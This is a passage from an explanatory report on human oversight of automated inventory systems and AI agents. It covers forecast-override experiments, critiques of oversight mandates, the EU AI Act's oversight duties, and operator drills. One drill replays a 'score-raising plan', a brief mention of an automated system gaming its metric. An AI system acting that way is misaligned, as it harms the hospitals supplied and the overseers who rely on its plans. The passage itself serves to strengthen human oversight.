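| Average effect on profitability | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| Where merchants helped | New products | New products and the most profitable ones |
| Where they did harm | Mature and declining products | Some less profitable products |

The web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele divides the products into ten equal groups by the previous year's profit. The top two groups produced about 97% of the net gain from the merchants' changes. In three of the lower groups, the algorithm did better alone. Merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, regardless of profit. They could have left most of those forecasts unchanged and kept nearly all the benefit.

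The appendix also explains how a well-informed person can make a forecast worse. Let *ε* be the algorithm's error and *η* the merchant's change to its forecast. The variance of the new error is

var(*ε* + *η*) = var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*)

The merchant's change always adds var(*η*) to the variance, because people are inconsistent. It reduces the variance overall only if it tends to offset the algorithm's error by enough to make cov(*ε*, *η*) less than −½ var(*η*). In the trial, var(*η*) was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065, so the changes added about 2,361 to the variance and removed about 4,130, a net reduction of roughly 1,770.

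The distributor's operator should expect a similar pattern. If a hospital has just phoned to say it is closing a ward, the operator knows something the forecast doesn't include, and changing the order will probably help. If the operator changes the order only because 4,000 units looks like a lot, the change is more likely to add noise.

In both experiments, the researchers measured profit while merchants did their normal work, with no trucks about to leave. Neither experiment tested how well people stop a harmful plan at night. The merchants also knew what each recommendation meant, since removing a slow-selling part from a store does not commit the software to hidden further steps. The results show that people can add information to an automated stock system, but they give little reason to expect the same from an operator who can't see the plan.

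### The case against relying on human oversight

Many governments require a person to oversee automated decisions. Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, examined 41 policy documents with this requirement and criticised the idea behind it. Sterz and colleagues summarise his criticism and the evidence on both sides.

Green's main objection is that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms, which they have not shown they can do. Research had not established that a person and an algorithm together reliably decide better than either would alone. People may defer too much to a system, which is known as automation bias, or trust it too little and override good outputs. Training and confidence scores help only sometimes. Requiring a human overseer can also make a flawed system look acceptable. Green wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a particular system before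 relying on them to do so.

Companies often automate decisions because they think software will decide better than people, yet they then ask the same people to catch the software's mistakes.

In reply, Sterz and colleagues point to cases in which operators caught automated errors, and to research on what helps them do so. One promising method, conformal prediction, has the software propose a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The software proceeds if the set contains one answer, and a person picks if it contains several. People who had to choose from such sets were more accurate on certain tasks. The drone experiment is a reason for caution, since limiting participants to two or four actions did not improve their decisions.

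These replies show that oversight can work, but not that it works in a particular warehouse. Green's demand for evidence is therefore reasonable, and a company can meet it by testing its operators. Suppose the distributor tests its operators on replayed nights and finds that they stop 30% of harmful transfers and 25% of harmless ones. As before, 5 of every 100 transfers are harmful, a harmful one costs $100,000 and stopping a harmless one costs $10,000. Over 100 transfers, the operators would prevent $150,000 of harm but cause $237,500 of waste, so the distributor would be better off without their intervention.

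If better information reduced the share of harmless transfers that operators stopped to 10%, the waste would fall to $95,000 and the operators would be worth having. This comparison leaves out rare disasters. A company might reasonably keep an operator who loses it a little money on ordinary nights but could prevent a catastrophic shortage, provided it has tested that ability too.

### What the EU AI Act requires

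The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes two ways a system can enter this class. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU product laws cover, or its intended use can fall within one of eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act.

Critical infrastructure is one of those areas, but the annex covers only AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Examples in the Act's introductory text include systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

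Ordinary inventory software usually falls outside these categories. The distributor's system uses roads but does not manage road traffic, and hospital supply chains are not on the infrastructure list. A fixed base-stock rule may not count as AI under the Act, because the definition requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs. However, if the distributor's software also assigned work to drivers based on their individual behaviour, it could become high-risk under the annex's employment rules.

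The Act's main duties on oversight divide the work between builder and deployer in much the way that Passi and Singh recommend:

- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically.
- Article 13 requires the builder to give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known risks and oversight measures, and how to collect and interpret its logs.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and bring it to a safe stop.
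- Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.

Sterz and colleagues read Article 14 as requiring oversight to meet a minimum level of effectiveness. A stop button would not meet that level if nobody knew when to press it.

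These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and in August 2027 for regulated products, but an amendment the Council of the EU approved in June 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. They also doubt that its oversight rules suit agents, which companies buy so that people don't have to take part in each step. The Act assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use, and that the law can divide responsibility neatly among the companies involved. An agent that changes its plans overnight and runs on another company's model fits neither assumption well.

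The distributor can still obtain much of this protection by contract. Passi and Singh advise deployers to insist, before they adopt a system, on access to incident records and a right to independent assessment. A buyer has more bargaining power at that point than after a failed delivery.

### Drills, rotation and manual practice

Harmful plans are rare, so operators get little practice at stopping them. If a serious fault occurs once every two years and four operators share the nights equally, each will face one about every eight years. One realistic drill a month, shared the same way, would give each operator three drills a year.

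Sterz and colleagues report that training people on a system's errors can help them recognise those errors later. But the benefits of training have been inconsistent, so the distributor should measure its own results. It could replay the score-raising plan at 02:00 on a copy of the system, without warning, and record how long the operator takes to notice the problem, understand it and press the button. If the total exceeds the 176 minutes before the trucks leave, the company will learn this without harming a hospital. Some drills should take place when the manager can't be reached, because that will also happen in real incidents.

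In experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. Having two operators take turns would help them stay attentive, but it doubles the staff. Covering an eight-hour night all year takes 2,920 hours, or about 1.7 people who each work 1,700 hours, so the distributor needs 3.4 people to keep two on duty. The incoming operator also has to catch up at every change, so half-hour turns may be too short for following a plan that takes all night.

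A cheaper option is to give a single operator other work between alerts, as long as it doesn't conflict with oversight. Packing urgent orders would be a poor choice because it would give the operator a reason to keep the trucks moving. Investigating the system's odd decisions from the night before would be better. It is also more interesting, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links a stimulating task and some autonomy to the self-control that Sterz and colleagues require.

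Manual practice has some experimental support. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found that people who briefly took a task back from automation were better at detecting its failures afterwards. In a 2014 simulator study by Casner and colleagues, airline pilots had kept most of their ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand, but had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position. This suggests that practice should include the thinking as well as the physical controls. Pressing the stop button does not exercise the equivalent skill at the distributor, which is working out which warehouse will run short by Thursday.

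Each operator could therefore plan one warehouse's orders by hand one night a month, before seeing the system's proposal. Comparing the two plans would show the operator where the system usually differs from a person, and would show the distributor whether the operator could take over. The operator's plan might be worse, so the distributor should start with easily replaced goods, such as gloves, and apply the usual limits to the operator's orders too.
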